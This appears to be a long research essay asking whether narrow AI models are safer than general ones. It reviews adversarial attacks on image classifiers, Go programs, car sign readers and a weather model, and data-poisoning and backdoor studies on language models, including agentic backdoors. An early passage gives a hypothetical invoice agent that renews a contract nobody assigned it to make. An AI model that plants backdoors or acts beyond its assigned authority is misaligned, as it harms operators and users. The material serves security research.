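*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to that essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Defenders of specialised models can make the stronger point that refusing to write emails would ruin a general chatbot but would not make an X-ray classifier less useful. A narrow model does not need to know a user's intentions to withhold help it cannot give. However, this protects only against harms outside the model's field. For example, a swindler could use an unmodified assistant that writes only marketing emails.

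### Does the argument refute specialisation or refine it?

The engineers' argument does show that the number of services a system offers is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An agent that only pays invoices is highly specialised by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' definition, but it might still be able to empty the company's account.

Yet the engineers' remedies are also a kind of narrowing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend designs that prevent an agent from performing arbitrary tasks. OpenAI tells companies to limit an agent's authority to the task at hand. Schneier and Raghavan warn that prompt injection gets worse when agents have tools, and they also want the drive-through agent trained only on food orders. All of these remedies restrict access and action, and El-Mhamdi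 and colleagues already count least privilege among the benefits of specialisation.

OpenAI also gives an example in which the agent's job matters as much as its permissions. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices aren't held up. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but a renewal is a new legal commitment, and nobody assigned the agent to make one. A list of permitted suppliers and payments would not reveal this mistake, so the operator also needs to define the agent's job.

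The invoice example also supports specialisation. OpenAI compares the agent with conventional software, which would stop because its rules do not cover renewals. The agent goes further because its model can work out that a renewal would serve the larger goal. A narrower model with the same access to payments might not have been able to make that connection, although it could still have paid a forged invoice.

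For hijacked or mistaken agents, the argument about topic is best read as a more exact version of the case for specialisation. Designers should first narrow the inputs, data and actions, because narrowing the topic alone achieves little. The remaining disagreement is whether a narrow model is any safer than a broad one with the same access.

### The disputed questions

The rival views lead to different predictions about five questions. Few of the writers address all five, so some entries in the table are inferred from a writer's argument rather than taken from an explicit forecast.

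| Question | The case for specialised models | "Narrow systems break too" | "Topic is the wrong measure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are narrow models harder to fool? | Yes: their inputs are shorter or of one kind, and many of them take no instructions | No: a determined attacker finds failures even in the easiest domains | Attackers can fool both kinds, and the harm depends on what the output sets in motion |
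| Are they harder to poison? | Yes: fewer parameters and more uniform data give a poisoner less room | Not reliably: a small, specialised dataset can also contain bad examples | It depends on who can contribute training data |
| Are they less useful to a misuser? | Yes, except in a few dangerous fields | Not within a dangerous field, where the specialised tool may be both capable and poorly guarded | It depends on what the model knows and on defences where people use its output |
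| Do they stay narrow? | Yes, if developers built them for one task; a restricted general model is less certain | Only until someone combines them with a general model | Limits on topic will fail more often than limits on access |
| Is it easier to prove things about them? | Yes: a single task is easier to specify | Only for simplified versions of the problem | The most useful guarantees will concern the system around the model |

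Whether a narrow model is harder to fool than a general one could depend on how researchers compare them. They might give a narrow X-ray classifier and a general model the same altered scans, which would show whether specialisation helps with that task. Or they might attack each system at its own job, which is closer to what an operator needs to know but compares very different failures. Rando and colleagues report an argument that the general model's job is easier in one respect, because a chatbot that should never explain how to build explosives can follow the same rule whatever the user types, while a classifier's right answer changes with the picture. They doubt that this makes jailbreaks easy to prevent, because a user can split a forbidden request into several innocent ones.

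The size and variety of a general model's training data make it easier to poison, but training in stages may make the poison less likely to last. Rando and colleagues point out that developers train a language model in stages, and that a later stage can overwrite what a poisoner planted earlier. Developers are often training against the behaviour the poisoner wants, such as harmful answers. Traditional narrow models usually had one training stage, so no later stage could overwrite the poison. If this effect is strong, a general model could be harder to poison than a narrow one, even though some of its data comes from dubious sources.

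The prediction about staying narrow also depends on what people do with a model after its release. Zakaria expects the boundaries between biological design tools, larger biology models and general AI to keep blurring, and warns that the risk changes when a general model plans the work and operates the tools. Users would no longer need the expertise to run a narrow tool, even though the tool itself would be as narrow as before.

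Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe careful design may keep an agent secure against prompt injection even if the language model inside it remains vulnerable. The hospital could then guarantee, for example, that no message from one patient will ever cancel another's appointment, without proving anything about how the general model responds to the message.

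## Are narrow models harder to fool?

Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to fool narrow systems. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, but some of the most revealing results come from Go programs, the traffic-sign readers in ordinary cars, and a weather model. The Go, traffic-sign and weather studies did not try the same attacks on a general model, so they cannot show whether narrow models are harder to fool than general ones. They do test the simpler claim that having one job and one kind of input makes a system hard to fool.

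### Small changes to images

Attacks on narrow models are older than modern AI. Rando and colleagues trace them to 2004, when a researcher described how to get spam past a filter. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph, and they named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". A year later Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many tiny changes that each shift the model's output in the same direction.

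Suppose a simplified X-ray classifier multiplies the brightness of each of its 50,176 pixels (224 by 224) by either +1 or −1, adds up the results, and reports pneumonia if the total passes a threshold. Random noise that moves every pixel one brightness step up or down mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by about √50,176 = 224. An attacker who knows the signs can move every pixel one step in the direction that raises the total, shifting it by 50,176. The two altered scans look the same to a radiologist, but the attacker's changes shift the total about 224 times as much.

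Real networks do more than add up pixels, but when the input changes very slightly they often behave much like a sum, and anyone who has the parameters can work out how to change each pixel to mislead the classifier. The attacker's advantage in this example comes from the number of pixels, so narrowing the task from recognising a thousand objects to recognising one disease would not reduce it.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. It works fairly well on easy problems. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) discusses experiments on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from roughly 10% to roughly 90% once the networks had about 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at 3 million.

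Success on handwritten digits has not carried over to images in general. In 2026, Rando and colleagues still considered the problem largely unsolved. They added that researchers do not fully understand why the weakness exists and that many tests of defences lack rigour. For example, methods for detecting altered images looked promising until newer attacks defeated them.

### The Go programs

An image classifier usually learns from a fixed set of pictures, and nobody tries to deceive it during training. A Go program learns by playing against itself, so it faces an opponent that is trying to win from the first game. Mathematicians have proved that idealised versions of this self-play converge on a strategy no opponent can exploit. Go therefore looked like a favourable case for robustness, even without the other advantages Tseng and colleagues saw in it, such as the limited choice of moves and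 the programs' superhuman skill.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches through possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

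The researchers trained an opposing program by having it play against frozen copies of KataGo and learn only from its own turns. It started against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, and their program had to follow the normal rules.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and their first successful opponent tricked KataGo into passing while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games.

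Researchers trained a new opponent against a patched version of the Go program KataGo, and it found a deeper weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, the opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched version and 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched one. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo somewhat, but the opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

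The opponent plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's skill against good players was therefore a poor guide to how it would fare in positions that good players rarely create.

Other Go programs also had the weakness. The computer opponent had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a very large handicap.

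In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an attacker was setting up the ring. The original opponent soon lost almost every game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

### Three attempts to repair them

Tseng and colleagues tried to fix this weakness with three defences. The table gives the results of new attackers at 65,536 visits, far more search than a program needs to play at a superhuman or top professional level.

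| Defence | What changed | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks | KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training games | 56% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and defence | Researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn, nine times | 42% |
| A different architecture | Researchers replaced the type of network that most Go programs use | 78% |

To test the practice defence, Tseng and colleagues attacked versions of KataGo from December 2023 and May 2024. Both had more than twice as much of this practice as the version that Wang, Gleave and colleagues beat. One attacker found an entirely new trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recover. This attacker won 91% of games against the December version at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo searched more. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack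 and a new ring attack to the training games. The May version still lost 56% of its games to yet another ring attack.

The repeated rounds simulated an arms race. Each defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and it soon won more than 95% of games against that attacker. But the last attacker, which trained for longer than its predecessors, still beat the last defender 42% of the time. This attacker had used about a quarter of the computation that went into the defender.

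Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against the final defender, without showing it any of the intermediate versions. This attacker used less than 5% of the defender's computation and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. The arms race had therefore made the program considerably harder to attack, but a determined attacker could still beat it.

Tseng and colleagues chose the new architecture to test a theory about the cause. Most Go programs use a convolutional network, which analyses small neighbourhoods of the board and combines the results. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. The team therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games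 against professionals. An attacker adapted to it won 78% of the time, and even the original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

Convolutional networks are therefore not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is. A program that trains only against copies of itself may never face the positions it misjudges. If so, self-play falls short of its theoretical promise in practice because real training explores too little of the game.

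The defenses made attacks require more compute, and Tseng and colleagues found that training against any fixed attack took little compute. They think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, none of the repaired programs could counter the ring attack as well as a novice can after a short explanation.

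### Traffic signs

Researchers have reported for years that stickers can hide a traffic sign from a recognition model, but they mostly tested academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the attacks on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four recent cars from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, including one that could read both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They rebuilt three published methods for hiding signs, designed the stickers using two publicly available recognition models, and drove each car past each resulting sign three times.

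This gave 30 combinations of car function, method and public model. Of these, 28 failed every time, and the other two, both against the stop-sign reader in the same car, worked on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attackers had not used to design the stickers. The method with the highest published success rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

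Part of the explanation may lie outside the recognition model. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had driven past the spot, even when the researchers showed the sign for one second and then hid it for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each. The chance that it works at all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

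The same memory makes it easier to make a car detect a sign that isn't real, because a single false detection is enough. An attack with a 10% chance of success at each of ten moments would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The researchers did not try false signs on the four cars, but they recalculated earlier laboratory results to allow for this kind of memory. The success rates of some hiding attacks fell from about 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

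Memory cannot explain all of the failed attacks in the road tests, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one car that the stickers fooled had it. The attackers knew nothing about the software inside the cars. They designed the stickers on public models and hoped they would also work on the cars, which is a weaker test than an adaptive attack. The researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, and three runs would probably miss an attack that works one time in ten. The study is good evidence that published attacks often fail against unfamiliar commercial systems, but weaker evidence that the cars would resist someone who bought one and experimented on it.

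### Weather forecasts

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) describes simulated attacks on GenCast, Google's weather forecasting model. GenCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from two recent snapshots, then repeats the process to forecast further ahead. The attackers, who knew everything about the model, altered the snapshots to see how far they could change the forecast.

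Imgrund and colleagues limited the noise they added to 0.25% of the size of the errors that forecasters already expect in such data. They chose 100 populous places and random dates in 2022, and tried to produce forecasts of extreme weather two days ahead. On average, noise of about 0.08% was enough for extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. They compare this to tampering with under 0.1% of the measurements, which is less than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies.

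At the full 0.25%, the researchers could raise the predicted wind by 30.7 metres per second, averaged over 12 hours, which is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. They could also hide real disasters. In one experiment, they erased the rain of Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020, from the forecast for the region they targeted. In another, they moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans. A statistical test detected only about 3% of the wind and heat attacks and 0.2% of the rain attacks, even though the researchers gave it exact information about the normal errors.

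A real attack would be harder than the researchers' experiment, which altered the combined grid of data that goes into GenCast. An attacker would have to alter satellite readings before forecasters merged them with other sources, and keep up the deception as new forecasts came out. The method needs the model's parameters, which are public for many leading weather models. Without them, an attacker might have to learn by trial and error, and a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days to provide 1,000 trials.

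GenCast only forecasts the weather, but the data behind such forecasts comes from nearly a hundred satellites, along with aircraft, ships, balloons and ground stations in many countries. Each is a possible entry point for an attacker. Forecasters could check an alarming prediction against a traditional physics-based model, but that would not help if an attacker had removed a storm from the forecast, because the forecast would look calm. Imgrund and colleagues therefore recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless forecasters can fully trust their data sources.

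The sign readers and GenCast are both narrow. The attacks on them differed mainly in how much the attackers knew about the model and how directly they could change its inputs. These two factors probably explain more of the difference in results than the breadth of the task does.

### Are smaller models sturdier?

Narrow models are often smaller than general ones, and Bubeck and Sellke proved a result that suggests smaller models may give an attacker more to exploit. It concerns a model's sensitivity, or Lipschitz constant, which is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the input. An attacker who can make only small changes to the input needs a sensitive model.

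Suppose a model has p parameters and learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers. Some of the labels are partly random, for instance because a scan is ambiguous. If the model fits the examples more closely than this randomness should allow, which large networks commonly do, then, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

sensitivity ≥ √(nd / p)

The proof works by counting functions. A function with low sensitivity stays close to its average over most high-dimensional data, a property called isoperimetry, so it can rarely match labels that vary at random. If the labels are coin flips, a given function with sensitivity L fits all n examples with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the expected number that fit the data is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is close to zero unless L² is at least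 about nd/p.

MNIST has 60,000 images of 28 by 28 = 784 pixels, so nd is 47,040,000. For a network with 100,000 parameters, the minimum sensitivity is √(47,040,000 / 100,000) = √470.4, or about 22. Larger networks can be much less sensitive:

| Parameters | Minimum sensitivity, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 22 |
| 1 million | 6.9 |
| 10 million | 2.2 |
| 47 million | 1 |

A developer who shrinks a network while keeping the same training data therefore raises the minimum. Training a large network and then compressing what it has learned into a small one does not avoid the problem, because Bubeck and Sellke show that this improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor. Stopping training before the model starts to fit the random part of the labels may avoid it, since the law then does not apply.

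The figures in the table are rough, because images contain less independent information than their pixel count suggests. In MNIST, for example, the corners are nearly always blank. Bubeck and Sellke consider effective dimensions between 15 and 150 more realistic. With 15 dimensions, the minimum for the 100,000-parameter network falls from 22 to √(900,000 / 100,000) = 3. They apply the same reasoning to ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, and estimate that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. As of 2021, the networks that researchers had trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to 1 billion parameters. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative.

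The law depends on a model's size relative to its data, so narrowness alone does not make a model worse. A narrow task may need fewer examples, and a model with 10,000 parameters trained on 6,000 digits has the same minimum as one with 100,000 parameters trained on 60,000. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' preference for fewer parameters may still be right for poisoning, which is a different kind of attack, but following it too far could make a model easier to fool with altered inputs.

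Size doesn't guarantee robustness either. The law sets only a minimum sensitivity. Extra parameters make a smooth fit possible, but a huge model can still be far more sensitive than the minimum if nothing in its training discourages it.

The original theory also did not cover a classifier's final label, which jumps from one value to another and so has no useful Lipschitz constant. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) closed this gap by measuring the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. They proved that a classifier that fits the data with about as many parameters as examples must have a small average distance, and that a large average distance requires on the order of nd parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the distance grew as they made the networks wider. But even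 when the average distance is large, some inputs are still very close to the boundary, and an attacker can choose to alter those.

### Waymo's record

The strongest evidence that a narrow AI system can be safe in practice comes from Waymo's driverless cars, which Marcus cited as an example of well-behaved specialised AI. Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

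An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) attributes the study to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the underlying rates, which cover about 50 million miles. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, and human drivers had 4.06.

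These are measures of reliability, which depends on how often a system fails in ordinary situations, whereas security depends on whether someone can find or create a situation where it fails. Suppose a car misreads one sticker pattern in a billion. That pattern would almost never appear in ordinary traffic, so the flaw wouldn't show up in crash statistics. But an attacker who discovered the pattern could put it on every stop sign in a town. KataGo also had an excellent record until someone trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

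Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, describe robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance", meaning that a system can improve in one without improving in the other. Waymo's record counts crashes in ordinary driving, so it can't show whether the company's cars are easy or hard to fool. The stickers in Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests mostly failed on other companies' cars.

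Even reliability can vary sharply between situations. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and Sataua reports that it paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Corrective measures taken after similar incidents in May had not kept the cars out of construction zones. No attacker was involved, but an unusual road layout that confuses a car by accident could also confuse it if someone set it up deliberately.

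Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, gave Sataua another reason for caution. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by earlier versions. This matters even more for security, because an update can introduce a weakness that no earlier test could have found.

### Errors that researchers can count

Failure is easier to define for a narrow model. We can check whether a Go program wins, whether a car displays the stop sign, or whether a wind forecast passes the threshold for extreme weather. Tseng and colleagues could therefore measure the attacker's success rate, at 42% after one defence and 78% after another, and anyone with the same programs can check the result.

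General models rarely allow such clear comparisons. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge a chatbot's answers. Some judges count any answer except a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. An attacker may also fool the judge. If a developer builds a safety filter that resembles the judge, the filter can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge.

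Any loss of performance from a defence is also easier to measure in a narrow system. When Wang, Gleave and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, they had the patched program play 1,000 games against the unpatched one at 2,048 visits. It won 461, so the patch had weakened it only a little. A chatbot that refused every request would be safe but useless, so a fair test of a safeguard has to consider everything people use the chatbot for.

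Other researchers can also repeat the tests more easily when the model stays the same. Go players and KataGo's developer independently confirmed the ring attack because the program was public and they could run the same version. Companies often update their chatbots without announcing it, which makes it hard to tell whether an attack stopped working because the model improved or because the company patched that one prompt. However, this advantage depends on openness as well as narrowness, and the software in the four cars was as closed as any chatbot's.

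Researchers can measure the wrong thing even when a model's task is narrow. Many earlier studies of traffic signs averaged an attack's success over separate camera frames, which overstated the danger of hidden signs for cars that remember what they have seen. Tseng and colleagues had to choose what "robust" should mean for a Go program, and they used three standards: the program should not make losing blunders that a human would avoid, an attacker should need a lot of computation to beat it, and it should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching for longer.

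Image researchers face the same difficulty with their limit of 8 steps per pixel. The limit gives everyone the same test, but Rando and colleagues treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. A sticker on a stop sign changes some pixels by far more than 8 steps, yet a human driver would still recognize the sign.

Still, a specialist can correct a bad measure of a well-defined task, as Wang, Xie and colleagues did for traffic signs. The hospital's X-ray classifier engineers could measure how many pneumonia cases it misses when an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 steps. They could then retrain it and test it against new attacks, and for some designs they could prove an upper limit on the errors. Their colleagues who run the appointments assistant could count the bookings an attacker changes, but they would have no comparable figure for everything else the general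 model inside it might output.

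## Are narrow models harder to poison?

An attacker who cannot alter a model's inputs may still be able to poison its training data, and tests of the finished model can easily miss a backdoor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect large models trained on mixed web data to be easier to poison. Recent experiments only partly support this. The number of poisoned examples, and the attacker's chances of getting them into the training set, seem to matter more than the set's size or variety.

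### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much poisoned text an attack needs. The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the study. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

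The planted behaviour was harmless, as the model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during training using perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. A perplexity increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

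Earlier studies had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. The poisoned documents in this study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, and the two ways of counting can be compared directly:

| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
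| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The number of documents an attacker had to plant stayed the same as the models grew, while the amount of text in which to hide them increased. Large models had looked safe when that number was expressed as a percentage of the training data, because hardly anyone could plant 155,000 documents.

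A supplier's guarantee that 99.999% of its text is clean can mislead in the same way. The remaining 0.001% could hold about 70 poisoned documents in the smallest model's training set, fewer than the 100 that failed, and about 1,550 in the largest model's, roughly six times the 250 an attacker needs. If poison is spread evenly across the web, a developer who collects more text will collect more poison, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues are right to worry about large datasets. But if an attacker can get 250 documents into either training set, the small model is no safer than the large one.

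The same pattern appears in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model meant to act as an agent. In those runs too, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold, and their share of the data was not consistently related to the outcome.

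Souly and colleagues did not show that anyone could poison a commercial chatbot this way. They planted only simple behaviours, their largest model was small by current standards, and they did not test whether a backdoor from the first round of training survives the later rounds that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves. Anthropic points out in its own account of the study that an attacker's main difficulty was already getting material into the data, more than the number of examples.

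### Getting in, and staying in

The open web gives attackers many places to plant text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, sampled 181,857 web pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They then simulated how a developer would extract the text and filter out poor pages, and estimated that about 0.13% of all pages would carry a planted comment into the final training set. That is roughly twice Wikipedia's share of documents in one widely studied collection. At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to post on well over 100,000 pages. The estimate rests on one public set of filters, and the researchers posted nothing on real websites, some of which would have blocked the comments.

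Poison that gets into the training data must also survive later training. Rando and colleagues suggested that later stages can overwrite it, and Graf and colleagues found some support for this. Graf's team trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two competing companies, then taught the models to follow instructions using clean data. The smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

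Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor that made an agent issue a harmful command. They first trained models on 100 billion tokens of text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. When poison made up 0.1% of the original text, the most effective kind of trigger produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 13% of prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. Another kind of trigger reached only 10.5% in the largest model.

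Clean training may have left this backdoor in place because it didn't teach the model a different response to the trigger. A preference between two companies is a more general tendency, which ordinary instruction data might remove. Neither group tested models nearly as large as those behind current chatbots, so it is unclear which trend would continue at that scale.

Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, 2,500 documents or 0.0005% of the text, and the weaker trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The harmful command was a more complicated behaviour and had to survive more training, and either difference could explain the gap. The figure of 250 documents therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for every backdoor in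 every model.

### False medical facts

A poisoner may not need a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in early 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular dataset for training language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that they replaced only 0.001% of the training tokens, or one in 100,000. The resulting models were more likely to make false medical statements.

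NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, reports that the standard public benchmarks for medical models failed to detect the poisoned ones. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and a model can answer nearly all of them correctly while giving dangerous advice on a subject the attacker chose. A hospital that compared a poisoned model with a clean one by their scores would have had no reason to prefer the clean one.

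To counter poisoning, Alber and colleagues checked a model's statements against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drugs treat which diseases. This check does not require finding the poison or even knowing that there was any. It suits a specialised model because medicine has such databases, while nobody has one for everything a general chatbot might be asked. However, it can only assess statements about relations that the database covers.

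The dataset was the Pile, a general collection of text used to train many language models. A medical model trained on general text is exposed to poisoning by anyone who can write some of that text, even if the model's job is narrow. Developers usually build medical language models this way, but a model trained only on vetted medical sources would avoid much of the risk.

The share of poisoned text may also matter more for misinformation than for a backdoor. A trigger phrase is rare, so few honest documents contradict what the poison teaches about it, whereas a false claim about a common drug has to compete with many true ones. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied a related kind of damage, the general loss of quality when part of the training text is corrupted. They measured how far perplexity on clean text rises above that of an unpoisoned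 model, and found that the increase roughly follows a power law:

increase in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

Halving the poisoned share would halve the damage if a were 1, and cut it to a quarter if a were 2. Halder and colleagues proved that a would generally be 2 if the model responded smoothly to the poison. In their experiments, a was not a whole number, and both C and a changed with model size and training length.

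The percentage of training data corrupted is therefore still the right measure for an attacker who only wants to make a model worse. By that measure, a narrow model is the easier target because its dataset is small. Corrupting 1% of 10,000 chest X-rays takes 100 files, while corrupting 1% of a billion web pages takes 10 million.

### Small datasets with few contributors

A small dataset gives a backdoor attacker one clear advantage, because the same number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share of it. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), a review of 41 security studies, concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise the kinds of models hospitals use. For image classifiers, it puts the number at about 200 to 400, whether the training set holds 10,000 images or a million. Much of the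 evidence comes from laboratory tests on general image collections, so the exact range may not hold for hospital scans.

Suppose an attacker plants 250 poisoned images in the hospital's training set, and the hospital's engineers check 100 images chosen at random. If the set has 10,000 images, 2.5% are poisoned, and the engineers have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰) of drawing at least one. If it has a million, 0.025% are poisoned, and the chance falls to about 2.5%. The engineers still have to recognise the poisoned image as suspicious, which is easier when the label is wrong than when the image has a faint mark in a corner.

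*SilentCall* suggests that small datasets can also make a backdoor easier to detect. In the fine-tuning runs, a backdoor usually stayed hidden only when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Of 36 models that were trained on such a mix and acquired the backdoor, 31 showed the planted behaviour on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. With too few clean examples, the model is more likely to misbehave on ordinary inputs, where its developers may notice. This helps only when the dataset is very small, since a few thousand clean examples are enough to hide a few hundred poisoned ones.

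A hospital's archive is also closed to the public, so an attacker can't poison it by posting comments on websites. Only staff and suppliers can write to it. Abtahi and colleagues regard insiders as the main threat, because technicians, data analysts and research coordinators add records as part of their jobs. One of them could contribute poisoned samples over several weeks without breaking into anything.

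Hospitals often pool data to get enough of it, which brings back some of the problems of a large dataset. Abtahi and colleagues consider 50 institutions that each contribute 20,000 samples. If one contributes 250 poisoned samples, they make up about 1.25% of its data but only 0.025% of the pool. In federated learning, each hospital trains on its own records and shares only changes to the model's parameters, so nobody else can inspect the samples. Privacy law permits some security checks across patients' records, but many hospitals avoid large-scale checks for fear of breaking the law. The hospital's X-ray collection may therefore rarely be inspected, even if inspecting it would be easy.

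Some narrow datasets are also open to outsiders. Models of DNA learn from public databases that accept sequences from researchers around the world. Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in *Poisoning the Genome* that poison is especially hard to find in this data, because people can't spot an odd string of genetic letters the way they can often spot an odd paragraph of text. A narrow subject can therefore make human inspection harder.

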